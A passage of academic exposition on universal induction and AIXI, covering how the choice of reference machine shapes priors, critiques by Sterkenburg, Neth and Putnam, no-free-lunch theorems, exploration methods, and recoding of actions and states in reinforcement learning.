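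Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI has this property gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Suppose another policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in some. The two policies must differ after some history. An environment can reproduce that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if π is not, since its program needs to contain only one history and one action.

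Hutter's stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, means having the maximum Legg-Hutter score, so it also depends on the machine. The paper concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence but may still serve as a gold standard. Hutter co-wrote the paper, so this conclusion also qualifies his own earlier claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

### The search for a natural machine

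An obvious response is that nobody would use these machines. The theorems show that bad universal machines exist, but not that an ordinary programming language is one of them. Turning this response into an argument requires a definition of a natural machine that excludes the bad ones.

Müller looked for such a definition in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). He illustrates the problem with a string s of a million coin flips. On an ordinary machine, which he calls U_nice, s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is a single 0. If the input starts with 1, it removes the 1 and runs the rest on U_nice. Both machines are universal, but s has a probability of more than one half on U_bad.

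Müller observed that U_bad needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. He proposed to rank machines by a random walk. Once a universal machine has read one bit of input, it can be treated as a new machine that takes only the remaining input. The walk keeps adding random bits, but the resulting machine must stay universal. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. They wouldn't depend on the starting machine, and they could serve as weights for averaging the machines' priors.

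Unfortunately, no such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of them are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

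A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has a 29 per cent chance of moving through new machines forever. In the long run, the share of time it spends at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus.

The walk does settle on some restricted sets of machines. In one of his examples, every machine resets to a chosen machine U whenever a chosen string appears in the input. If that string is ten bits long, U gets a share of at least 1/1,024. But the result then depends on the chosen string and U, which is the kind of choice the method was meant to avoid.

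Müller argues that every other method will fail as well. If the walk settles on a set of machines, renaming all their outputs by a computable one-to-one rule gives another set on which it settles, with the same shares. Nothing in the mathematics favors one set over the other. This is the equivalence described earlier between changing the machine and recoding the data. A string doesn't determine which object it describes, so a theory about strings alone can't establish which naming is natural.

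A more modest proposal is to accept a machine U′ only if U′ and an agreed machine U have short interpreters for each other. The table gives upper bounds on the interpreters' lengths for the three bad priors, omitting constants.

| Prior | Bits needed to run U′ on U | Bits needed to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | log₂(1/ε) |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) | 0 |

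The test excludes the indifference prior, whose mask would take about four billion bits for Hutter's intended lifetime. It does not exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven bits to run U. To run the dogmatic machine, U needs a description of itself, of π and of ε. For a policy like "always press A", this could easily fit into a few thousand bits, well under the 100,000-bit limit Hutter suggested. A limit of five bits would exclude this dogmatic machine, but it would probably also exclude almost every pair of real programming languages.

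Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the test only moves the choice to the agreed machine U. Someone who starts from a dogmatic machine can apply the same test and find that the machine passes.

A symmetric prior, an idea from Legg and Joel Veness, gives each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r, so a policy that acts at random scores 1/2. Symmetry weakens the dogmatic prior but doesn't eliminate it. For every environment that punishes a departure from π forever, an equally likely one rewards it forever. The expected reward for departing is about 1/2, so the agent abandons a policy that yields 0.3 but sticks to one that yields 0.6, even if another action would yield 1.

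### Averaging over all machines

If no machine stands out, one could start with all of them and use data to decide among them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, by Nathan Young, develops this idea for a different purpose, to describe learning from a data set.

Solomonoff's theory predicts the continuation of a single string. To learn from a thousand documents, it has to join them into one string, so their order becomes part of the data. If someone has sorted them alphabetically, the predictor learns about the sorting as well as the documents, and it may settle on a program more complicated than the process that wrote them.

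Young's predictor instead starts with a hyperprior, which assigns a weight to every universal machine. Each machine predicts each document from scratch. After a document x, the predictor multiplies the weight of machine U by the probability that U assigned to x. Suppose two machines start with equal weights, and one assigns each document twice the probability that the other does. After 30 documents, the odds between them are about a billion to one. The order of the documents doesn't affect the final weights, because the same factors are multiplied in any order.

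As in the usual error bound, if the process that generates the data has a weight of 2^(−50) in the hyperprior, the total extra loss over the whole data set is less than 50 bits. For a thousand documents, that averages less than 0.05 bits per document. The paper compares reweighting the machines to training a language model, and it compares joining documents to placing them one after another in the model's input. It cites an experiment by Yu Zhao and colleagues in which models did better when documents were kept separate during training.

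Averaging doesn't remove the choice of machine, however. Young proves that averaging over all universal machines can give exactly the same set of priors as choosing a single one. One direction is straightforward, since a weighted average of weighted averages is itself a weighted average.

For the other direction, let ξ be any universal prior and c any average over all the machines. Because ξ is universal, it contains c with some positive weight. Subtracting a small share δ of c from ξ and rescaling the rest gives a new universal prior ξ′, which belongs to some machine on the list. Then ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc, so ξ is also an average over all the machines.

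The theorem applies to the dogmatic prior too, so some hyperprior over all universal machines averages to the dogmatic prior. The paper acknowledges that its predictor depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. Its lesson for the search for natural machines is that a class of priors with better properties cannot allow arbitrary weights on all the machines, because arbitrary weights can produce every universal prior.

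### Shared histories and forced actions

Hutter usually replies to worries about the choice of machine that real observers share a long history, which outweighs differences in their starting beliefs. A long history does not help against the dogmatic prior. As long as the agent follows π, the environment ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does, even if the first percept is an encyclopedia. The agent can read a thousand reports of people who pressed B and prospered, and the odds in favor of ν remain 100 to 1. Such reports would refute the cruder hypothesis that B ruins anyone who presses it, but ν concerns only what happens when this agent presses it.

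The agent needs evidence about what happens when it departs from its policy, and a trainer can provide this by temporarily choosing its actions. Forcing the agent to press B once is enough to eliminate ν if a positive reward follows.

A malicious designer could get around a training period by choosing an environment that punishes departures only after training ends. Specifying the date might take another 30 bits, which the designer can build into the machine as easily as the rest. A training period therefore protects better against an unlucky choice of machine than against a hostile one. It also can't include the experiments that would matter most, since a trainer who isn't sure that B is safe has the same reason not to press it as the agent does.

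### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI explores only when its beliefs make exploring seem worthwhile, so a bias against exploring persists. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI can fail in this way under any universal prior, not just one designed to be bad. In some environments, the agent eventually judges its current behavior good enough and stops exploring, so it never discovers a better option that becomes available later.

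One remedy is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In the example with two buttons, about 99 draws in 100 yield ν, and the agent keeps pressing A. The rest yield ordinary environments, and in some of them B is the better button. Eventually the agent presses B, collects a positive reward and drops ν.

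Thompson sampling has a guarantee that AIXI lacks. In every environment to which the prior gives positive weight, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value, both measured from the current turn onward, shrinks to zero over time. The choice of machine affects only how long this takes. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions, the agent's average loss per turn compared with the best policy goes to zero.

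The guarantee doesn't cover any finite number of turns, and it comes with no general rate of convergence. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. Once an agent is in a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal from then on. To meet the guarantee in all environments, an agent has to enter every possible trap, because any of them might contain a large reward.

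Even without traps, exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 1,001 levers, where the first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 turns, an agent that maximizes expected reward stays with the first lever and falls 10 short of the best possible total. Thompson sampling always acts on a guess about which lever gives 1, so it tries about 500 levers before it finds the right one and falls about 500 short.

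Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp instead explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and it lowers that threshold over time. Its average gap to the best possible value also goes to zero on every universal machine, under a condition on how far ahead it looks. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions it already considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

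How much an agent should explore depends on the dangers it faces. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and the only experiment that can tell them apart would destroy the world if the first theory is true. Whether the agent should run it depends on the probability of the first theory, which has to come from the prior. An agent that explores at a fixed rate would decide without considering that probability, so adding exploration reduces its dependence on the prior only by ignoring the prior where it may be right.

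### One agreed machine

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They note that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, since one can design a code that assigns short codewords to the strings the prior favors. They also accept that a universal prior can assign arbitrary probabilities to strings up to a given length. They propose measuring how accessible a hypothesis is to a particular observer instead of looking for absolute simplicity.

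To do this, they separate an observer's knowledge from their preferred programming language, which the choice of machine usually combines. Everyone uses the same fixed machine U, and each observer's knowledge goes on the second tape, q, which they call an oracle. Observers can then disagree because they have different information, but not because they favor different programming languages. Ebtekar and colleagues consider fixing U only a weak commitment, since the tape can also hold interpreters for other languages. They add that one can choose U so that all the constants in their results are small.

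A sharper form of their bound on the extra loss also subtracts the information about the data that is on the observer's tape but not in the rival's code. An observer whose tape holds enough of this information can therefore have a lower loss than a rival that has some private knowledge.

The bad priors depend on choosing the machine to suit a particular policy, which is no longer possible once a machine has been agreed on. The dogmatic machine gives a short code to one particular threat, so its designer has to choose π before the machine. If U is already fixed and has no such shortcut, the threat must be spelled out in full. If that took 60 bits, the threat's weight relative to the ordinary environments would be about 10^(−18). An environment that rewards the same departure from π forever should take about as many bits, so the two would roughly cancel.

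But agreement alone doesn't guarantee that U is free of such shortcuts, and the bound can't be used to check for them, because it covers only the prediction of a given sequence, not the choice of actions. The dogmatic prior predicts nearly as well as ξ when the agent follows π. With ε = 0.01, it gives every such history just over half the probability that ξ does, so its total loss over the agent's whole life is less than one bit higher.

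## The view that no prior is universal

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, some philosophers would deny that the resulting prior is universal, because they think no prior can be. Many Bayesians think a rational agent's probabilities must be consistent with one another and change by Bayes' rule, but that rationality doesn't determine where they start. A prior encodes the agent's assumptions about which patterns to expect, and assumptions that help in some worlds hurt in others. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defends this view against Solomonoff's theory in *Solomonoff induction*.

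Even the universal prior assumes that some program, perhaps with random input, generates the data. This assumption is much weaker than those of an ordinary statistical model, but it could be false. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the computability restrictions of statisticians. To rule out an uncomputable world, one has to argue that every physical process is computable, a claim Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

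### Reliable predictors and optimal predictors

A predictor could be called "universal" because it is reliable or because it is optimal. It is reliable if its probabilities approach the true ones whenever a computable process produces the data. It is optimal if it does about as well as any computable predictor, whatever produces the data.

Reliability depends on what the world is like, since an uncomputable world could make the predictor fail. Optimality instead restricts the competing predictors to computable ones. That restriction is easier to defend, because people can use only methods they can carry out. Some computable predictor may do well even in an uncomputable world, as Laplace's does on the coin with an uncomputable bias, and an optimal predictor must then do about as well.

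Sterkenburg compares optimality to an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach granted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it will succeed if any method does.

### Why a mixture nearly matches its best member

For a fixed pool of predictors, the proof of optimality takes two lines. Give each predictor μᵢ in the pool a positive weight w(i), with weights that add up to at most 1. The mixture assigns to a string x the probability

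ξ(x) = Σ w(j) · μⱼ(x), summed over the predictors j

No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i) · μᵢ(x) for every i. Taking negative logarithms turns these probabilities into losses:

loss of ξ − loss of μᵢ = log(μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log(1 / w(i)) = −log w(i)

The earlier bound on prediction errors comes from averaging the same inequality over data drawn from the true environment. The limit here involves no averaging, so it holds for every sequence, even one an adversary picks.

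Suppose one weather forecaster always gives rain a probability of 90 per cent, another always gives it 10 per cent, and a mixture weights them equally. After ten rainy days, the first has assigned the sequence a probability of 0.35, the second 10^(−10) and the mixture 0.17. The mixture's total log loss, in base 2, is one bit more than the better forecaster's. After ten thousand rainy days, the difference would still be one bit.

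The pool can also contain every computable predictor. Programs can be numbered, so suitable weights exist, and the mixture has a low loss whenever some computable predictor does. But Sterkenburg points out that this mixture is not itself computable, so it is ruled out if only computable methods count as usable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No construction can avoid this problem. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no method of induction can both be computable and detect every computable pattern. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal logic of induction, which Putnam wanted to meet both requirements.

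Take any computable predictor p and build a sequence against it, one bit at a time:

1. Run p on the bits written so far to get its probability that the next bit is 1.
2. If that probability is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise, write a 0.
3. Return to step 1 with the longer sequence.

Since p is computable, the sequence is too. At each step, p gives the actual next bit a probability of at most 1/2. It therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), so its loss is at least n bits and grows without limit. A program that contains p and follows the recipe predicts the same sequence without error.

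Laplace's rule is a good example. It gives a 1 the probability (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2), which starts at 1/2, so the recipe writes a 0. The probability falls to 1/3, so the recipe writes a 1. The probability then returns to 1/2, which produces a 0, and falls to 2/5, which produces a 1. The sequence that defeats the rule is 010101…, which has an obvious pattern.

A designer might patch Laplace's rule by putting half of the starting belief on 010101… and half on the original rule. The patched predictor gives an opening 1 a probability of 1/4, so the recipe writes a 1. This refutes the alternating hypothesis and leaves all the belief on Laplace's rule. The new defeating sequence is 10 followed by 010101….

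Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend universal induction, accept that a patched predictor will always need another patch. They note that the predictor that succeeds on the defeating sequence needs only about as much computing time as the one that fails. Adding many such successful predictors to a mixture makes the mixture far slower, and a new sequence can still defeat it.

How much this matters depends on the environment. Generating the defeating sequence requires running p at every step, so the weather is unlikely to produce it by accident if p is sophisticated. But an opponent with a copy of the agent could produce it deliberately.

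### Semi-computable measures

Solomonoff's theory is meant to avoid the diagonal argument by using a device from the theory of computation, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. Suppose a program could list every computable function that gives an answer for every input: f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1. Then g is computable and always gives an answer, so it should be on the list, but it differs from each fᵢ at the input i. Therefore, no program can produce such a list.

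The argument fails if the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs. If the program for g is number k, then g(k) would have to equal g(k) + 1, which is a contradiction only if g halts on input k. A program can easily produce this longer list by going through all possible program texts.

Levin enlarged the pool of probability distributions in the same way. He included every semi-computable semimeasure, meaning one that a program can approximate from below. A program can list them all, and their mixture is also a semi-computable semimeasure. M is such a mixture, so it belongs to the pool and dominates every member of it.

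Sterkenburg objects that this holds only for the probabilities of whole strings. A forecaster needs the probability that the next bit is 1, which is M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. Suppose that after an hour the estimate of M(x1) is 0.01 and the estimate of M(x) is 0.04, so the forecast is 25 per cent. The estimate of M(x) then rises to 0.10, which lowers the forecast to 10 per cent. Later the estimate of M(x1) rises to 0.08, and the forecast becomes 80 per cent. The forecast eventually settles, but there is no way to know when that has happened.

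Leike and Hutter first proved that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. Sterkenburg's shorter proof has the form of Putnam's. If such a program existed, we could start with a string of ones. An endless string of ones is computable, so the predictor must at some point give the next 1 a probability above 1/2. We can detect this by running the program, because its estimates never decrease. We then write a 0 there and continue with ones until the same thing happens again. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, each of which the predictor gave a probability below 1/2. This contradicts M's reliability.

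One could enlarge the pool again to include every predictor whose forecasts a program can reach in the limit. Putnam's original argument would still apply, with the ordinary computer replaced by a machine that can look up whether any program halts. The same is true at every further level.

Sterkenburg also asks how someone would use such a predictor in practice. A forecaster with a deadline must stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies. If no computable rule decides this, it is hard to argue that anyone could use the method.

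If defenders gave up on optimality and claimed only reliability, they would no longer need semimeasures, because the plain mixture over all computable distributions is reliable too. Its probabilities add up to 1, and Sterkenburg finds its assumption about the world more natural. He also rejects the view that Levin's definition is the best available compromise. He argues that if a universal predictor has to be both computable and universal, then only coming close to both means that no such predictor exists.

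Hutter's theorems still hold, since he never claimed that anyone could run AIXI. The argument concerns what designers of agents that do run can learn from the theorems.

### Whether the prior justifies Occam's razor

As Sterkenburg points out, M predicts well in every computable world because of its dominance, and any other positive weights over the same pool would provide dominance too. The theory therefore doesn't prove Occam's razor, even though M favors short programs.

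The bound of −log w(i) shows the circularity. A prior that puts half its weight on one extremely complicated environment learns that environment with a loss of at most one bit. M learns simple environments quickly because it assigns them large weights at the start. If simple environments are common, that is a fortunate choice, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are.

The link to short programs also depends on how one describes the prior. Solomonoff fed his machine fair coin flips, so a program's weight depends only on its length. If the coin instead lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of 100 ones has a weight of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, while a program of ten zeros has a weight of 1 in 10 billion. Yet the two coins give exactly the same set of priors, taken over all suitable universal machines. Every Solomonoff prior therefore has a description in which length alone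 doesn't determine a program's weight.

Averaging over machines doesn't restore the link, since the averages in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* can reproduce any universal prior.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, extend the charge to neural networks. They grant that statistics has one theorem supporting a preference for simplicity. It concerns the capacity of a class of models, roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is low and the training sample is large enough, a model from the class will probably do about as well on new cases as in training.

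But a class can have low capacity even if its rules are complicated. In the evolution example from Ebtekar and colleagues, creatures survived if their rules returned 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. One such rule returns every number unchanged. Another, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which turns 0 into 9. The first rule belongs to the 361 rules of the form ax + b, and the second to the 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The two classes are equally small, and the theory gives no way to tell which of them contains a good rule.

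The number of parameters is no better as a guide. The curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but their capacity is infinite.

The theorem does not cover large neural networks, because they can fit even random labels almost perfectly. They still do well on new cases when the labels are real. In 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson, and separately Chris Mingard and colleagues, attributed this to the networks' built-in preference for functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to its success on new cases. In their view, the explanation rests on a substantive assumption about the data, and calling it Occam's razor makes it look like a familiar rule of method.

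They discuss three possible defenses of the assumption but endorse none. The first is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe when stated so generally. The second is that the way people collect and organize data may leave simple patterns for a machine to find. The third is to defend the assumption only for particular kinds of task.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of the universal prior can't give both of their standard answers to critics. They answer the complaint that the prior depends on the machine by saying that the priors of different machines converge as data arrive, and they answer the complaint that nobody can compute it by saying that people can approximate it.

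Defenders of universal priors could rely on convergence. Any two Solomonoff priors, once rescaled into proper probabilities, rule out the same events, because each dominates the other. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions merge, except on a set of sequences to which both assign probability zero. But Solomonoff priors are appealing as universal pattern detectors because they rule out no computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, no computable prior has that property, so this kind of convergence is available only to agents that cannot be built.

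Now suppose they use computable approximations. For any such approximation, Putnam's method constructs a computable sequence that the approximation gives probability zero. A different approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability, while giving zero to another. The merging theorem then no longer applies, and the two approximations' predictions may differ forever.

In a variant of one of Neth's examples, one predictor treats every bit as the flip of a fair coin. Putnam's recipe builds the sequence 000000… against it. A second predictor splits its belief equally between 000000… and the fair coin. After 20 zeros, the second predictor is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the next bit is zero, while the first stays at 50 per cent. The second predictor considered this outcome as likely as not from the start. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018)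 that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two toward maximal disagreement.

One might require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events. They would then converge, but none of them could learn a certain computable pattern, and the theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions. One might also object that the agent's real beliefs are the uncomputable prior and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold beliefs it cannot compute.

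The dilemma shows only that convergence can fail, not that it usually does. If two designers use the same list of hypotheses and differ only in the positive weights they assign, their predictions still merge in the sense of the 1962 theorem. But data can't resolve a disagreement about which hypotheses to put on the list.

Sterkenburg adds that the term "approximation" rules out very little, because any computable prediction method approximates Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. Agreeing on a machine would make the term more restrictive. Even then, every approximation lacks the one property that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive, and Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible.

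### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert and others reached a similar conclusion by counting. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and has to guess whether each of the other two is good (G) or bad (B). The table shows the number of wrong guesses for every possible truth.

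| True labels of the two untasted kinds | Guess BB | Guess BG | Guess GB | Guess GG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BG | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| GB | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GG | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every guess is wrong, on average, about one of the two kinds. The table is the same for each of the 64 possible results of the six tastings, so the average error over all 256 labelings is also one half, however the taster uses the evidence.

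The general theorem covers any finite set of cases with k possible labels. Every learner's error rate on unseen cases, averaged uniformly over all labelings, is (k − 1)/k, or 90 per cent with ten labels. This is because each of the k labels occurs equally often at any unseen case among the labelings that agree with the training data.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, he argued that cross-validation, which picks the method that did best on data held back from training, has no better formal justification than picking the method that did worst.

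Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it depends on the uniform average. Weighting all labelings equally means treating each unseen label as a coin flip, regardless of the labels already seen, which makes learning impossible. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who observed that the same assumption, applied to infinite sequences of bits, gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can produce.

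Wolpert answered that a different weighting could favor any algorithm, so anyone who uses one must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify the uniform weights just as much, and that he hasn't.

They still make a weaker claim that doesn't rely on an average. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Putnam's sequence is an example of such a situation.

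Many standard methods avoid this difficulty by taking a class of models chosen for the task as input along with the data. One can then ask whether a method does as well as possible relative to that class. The bound of −log w(i) is a guarantee relative to a class, since it compares the mixture only with the members of its pool.

### A simplicity-weighted average

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, also argue against the uniform average. It implies that even after people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one. They replace it with the universal prior, rescaled so that the weights of all labelings add up to 1, and prove that learners then differ in average performance.

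Their theorem concerns two labels, 0 and 1, and the 2^n cases that n bits can describe. The learner sees the labels of all but k cases. For large enough n, some learner has an expected error below one half. It guesses 1 for the remaining cases if every training label was 1, and otherwise makes a guess that is wrong at most half the time on average. The labeling "always 1" has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed positive number however large n becomes. The program for a labeling with an exception among the last k cases must also specify where the exception is, which takes about n bits at a typical place. Such labelings therefore have less weight, and when every training label was 1, guessing 1 is right more often than wrong.

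Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this result "extremely weak", since an error of 49.999 per cent would satisfy it. They get more from a learner that always picks the simplest labeling consistent with the data. If the training data are a random fraction θ of N cases, and the true labeling has a complexity of K bits given the cases, the share of errors on the rest is at most about

2K / (θN)

for small θ and a simple set of cases. With a million cases, a tenth of them labeled, and a labeling of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 2 per cent, before adding constants that they put at 100 to 500 bits each. If K is close to N, the formula promises nothing. Nearly all labelings are like that, which is why the uniform average comes out as it does.

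The training cases also have to be well spread. For example, each of the 16 four-bit strings could be labeled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings in numerical order sees only the label 0, concludes that the label is always 0, and gets the other eight wrong. A random selection would almost certainly have revealed the rule. An agent can't count on random selection, because its own actions help determine what it sees.

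Lattimore and Hutter concede that a preference for simplicity is still a bias, but they call it universal because it favors no type of structured problem over another. They also concede that their learner is uncomputable and that no-free-lunch results hold for some non-uniform averages too.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems "misguided" and says that general learning needs only some structure in the environment, of whatever type. This is true for the ideal predictor, which can find any computable pattern, but not for computable predictors. For each of those, Putnam showed how to construct a highly structured sequence that it fails to predict.

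### Answers from 2025 and 2026

One answer, proposed by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen in 2025, is that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that he accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that explaining why induction works requires adopting some basic principle. They reply that merely asserting that the world is simple does little to explain the success of machine learning.

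Ebtekar and colleagues accept that some bias has to come before all data, and they concede more to the critics than Hutter did in his early papers. Following Schurz, they ask only that a predictor do nearly as well as the methods accessible to its user, which are those with short programs from the user's point of view.

In their example with the numbers from 0 to 18, access distinguishes the rule "return x" from its cubic rival, whereas counting does not. Anyone can write a predictor that settles on "return x" after the first observation. To settle on the cubic rule that early, a predictor would have to contain information equivalent to the observations still to come. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore don't need to claim that the world is simple.

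Their theorem ignores computing time, which remains the weak point. They expect that a real learner can't commit to a complete prior at the start. It keeps finding new candidate programs, so its bias builds up as it learns.

They suggest that general AI systems should aim to meet their bound, at least against rivals that use much less computation. The mixture proof shows that a modest version of this goal is achievable. A computer can run every predictor of up to l bits for at most t steps per forecast and mix the results. This mixture is computable, and its loss exceeds that of each member i by at most −log w(i). Putnam's sequence does not break this guarantee, because predicting it by the recipe requires running the whole mixture, which takes more than t steps.

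The drawback is that the limits l and t determine which patterns the learner can find. Sterkenburg would count these limits among the learner's inductive assumptions. He advises designers to work out which assumptions are built into their learning method and which kinds of data those assumptions suit.

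## Whether recoding actions and rewards changes what an agent can learn

Designers can also build assumptions into the code in which an agent sends its actions and receives its rewards. The choice of code matters little for prediction, because a computable recoding changes the complexity of the environment by at most a constant. For prediction, this supports Hutter's remark that even the smallest interface will do, since one can send any symbol as a series of bits. But an agent also has to plan and explore, and Hutter and two of his doctoral students, Sultan Majeed and Elliot Catt, have worked out how recoding affects both.

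### One action as a series of small choices

*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) replaces each choice from a large set of actions A with several choices from a small alphabet. If the alphabet contains only 0 and 1, this is called binarisation. Every action gets its own code of d symbols. With five actions and three-bit codes, three of the eight codes are left over, so one action gets all three as extra codes.

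A middle layer then sits between the agent and the environment:

1. The agent sends one symbol.
2. If the code is still incomplete, the layer stores the symbol, repeats the last observation as a dummy and returns a reward of 0.
3. When the d-th symbol arrives, the layer decodes the action, passes it to the environment and returns the real percept.

The discount factor has to change too. Majeed and Hutter use an agent with an unlimited lifetime and a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward n turns away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. Each real turn now takes d steps, so the factor per step must be γ^(1/d) to keep the factor per turn at γ. With ten-bit actions, leaving the factor per step at 0.99 would lower the factor per turn to 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and the agent would care about roughly the next ten turns instead of the next hundred.

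Their example has four actions, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent first chooses between the pairs {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and then between the two actions in that pair. Suppose the situation is the same every turn, the actions give rewards of 0, 1, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, and the discount factor γ is 0.81, so the new discount factor is 0.9. The best policy always takes 01 and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

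| Action | Reward | Value, with the best play afterwards | Value of its first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| 01 | 1 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4.86 | 4.38 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 4.76 | 4.38 |

The value of a first symbol is the value of the best action still available after it, times 0.9 for the extra step. The agent therefore sends 0. At the second step, the values are the same as in the original problem, so it sends 1.

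The same holds for longer codes, because the values of all options at a given step shrink by the same factor and so keep their order. Majeed and Hutter prove that a policy whose value is within γ^((d−1)/d) · ε of the best in the recoded problem is within ε of the best in the original one. Their proof covers environments that depend on the whole history and applies to any one-to-one code.

Sending an action as several symbols can break the Markov property. In a Markov environment, the agent normally needs only the latest observation, which is the state. But when the middle layer repeats that observation after the first symbol, the agent also needs to know which symbol it sent. The middle layer can supply this by adding the symbols sent so far to the observation. In the example, each state s becomes three: s itself, s after a 0 and s after a 1.

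A binary code turns each state into |A| − 1 states, where |A| is the number of actions. With 1,024 actions, a table of values grows from 1,024 cells per original state to 1,023 × 2 = 2,046. Recoding alone therefore moves the difficulty from the actions to the states. Majeed and Hutter still expect it to help methods like Q-learning, which update the value of one choice from the estimated value of the next, but they leave demonstrating this to future work. They expect less benefit for some kinds of tree search.

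The main drawback of recoding each action as d bits, chosen one per step, is that the planning horizon becomes d times longer. If the agent's actions are images of 65,536 bits, looking one turn ahead takes 65,536 steps. An exhaustive search ends with no more branches than in the original problem, because 2^d bit sequences replace 2^d actions and the dummy percepts, being certain, add no branches. But a planner limited to 20 steps covers 20 turns in the original problem and only two after ten-bit actions are recoded.

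The choice of code also affects early learning. Suppose the agent in the example still picks its second symbol at random. It receives an average reward of 0.5 after a 0 and 0.55 after a 1, so at first it favors the pair that doesn't contain the best action. If the code had paired the actions with rewards 1 and 0.6, the averages would be 0.8 and 0.25, and the agent would favor the pair that contains the best action. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a clever code might make the best actions easier to learn, although the theorems hold for any code.

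### Merging histories into a limited number of states

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives a criterion for merging an agent's histories that works in all environments. The agent merges two histories if each action has nearly the same value after one as after the other. Hutter had earlier seen no obvious measure of similarity that was valid in all environments.

For each history, there are |A| numbers, one per action, giving the best value the agent can still reach after taking that action. Suppose we divide the range of possible values into small bins and treat two histories as the same state if all their numbers fall into the same bins. These states need not have the Markov property, but Hutter proved that if the agent plans as though they did, the resulting policy is nearly optimal in the real environment.

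If there are n bins, there are at most n^|A| states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerated loss of ε, a sufficient number of bins is

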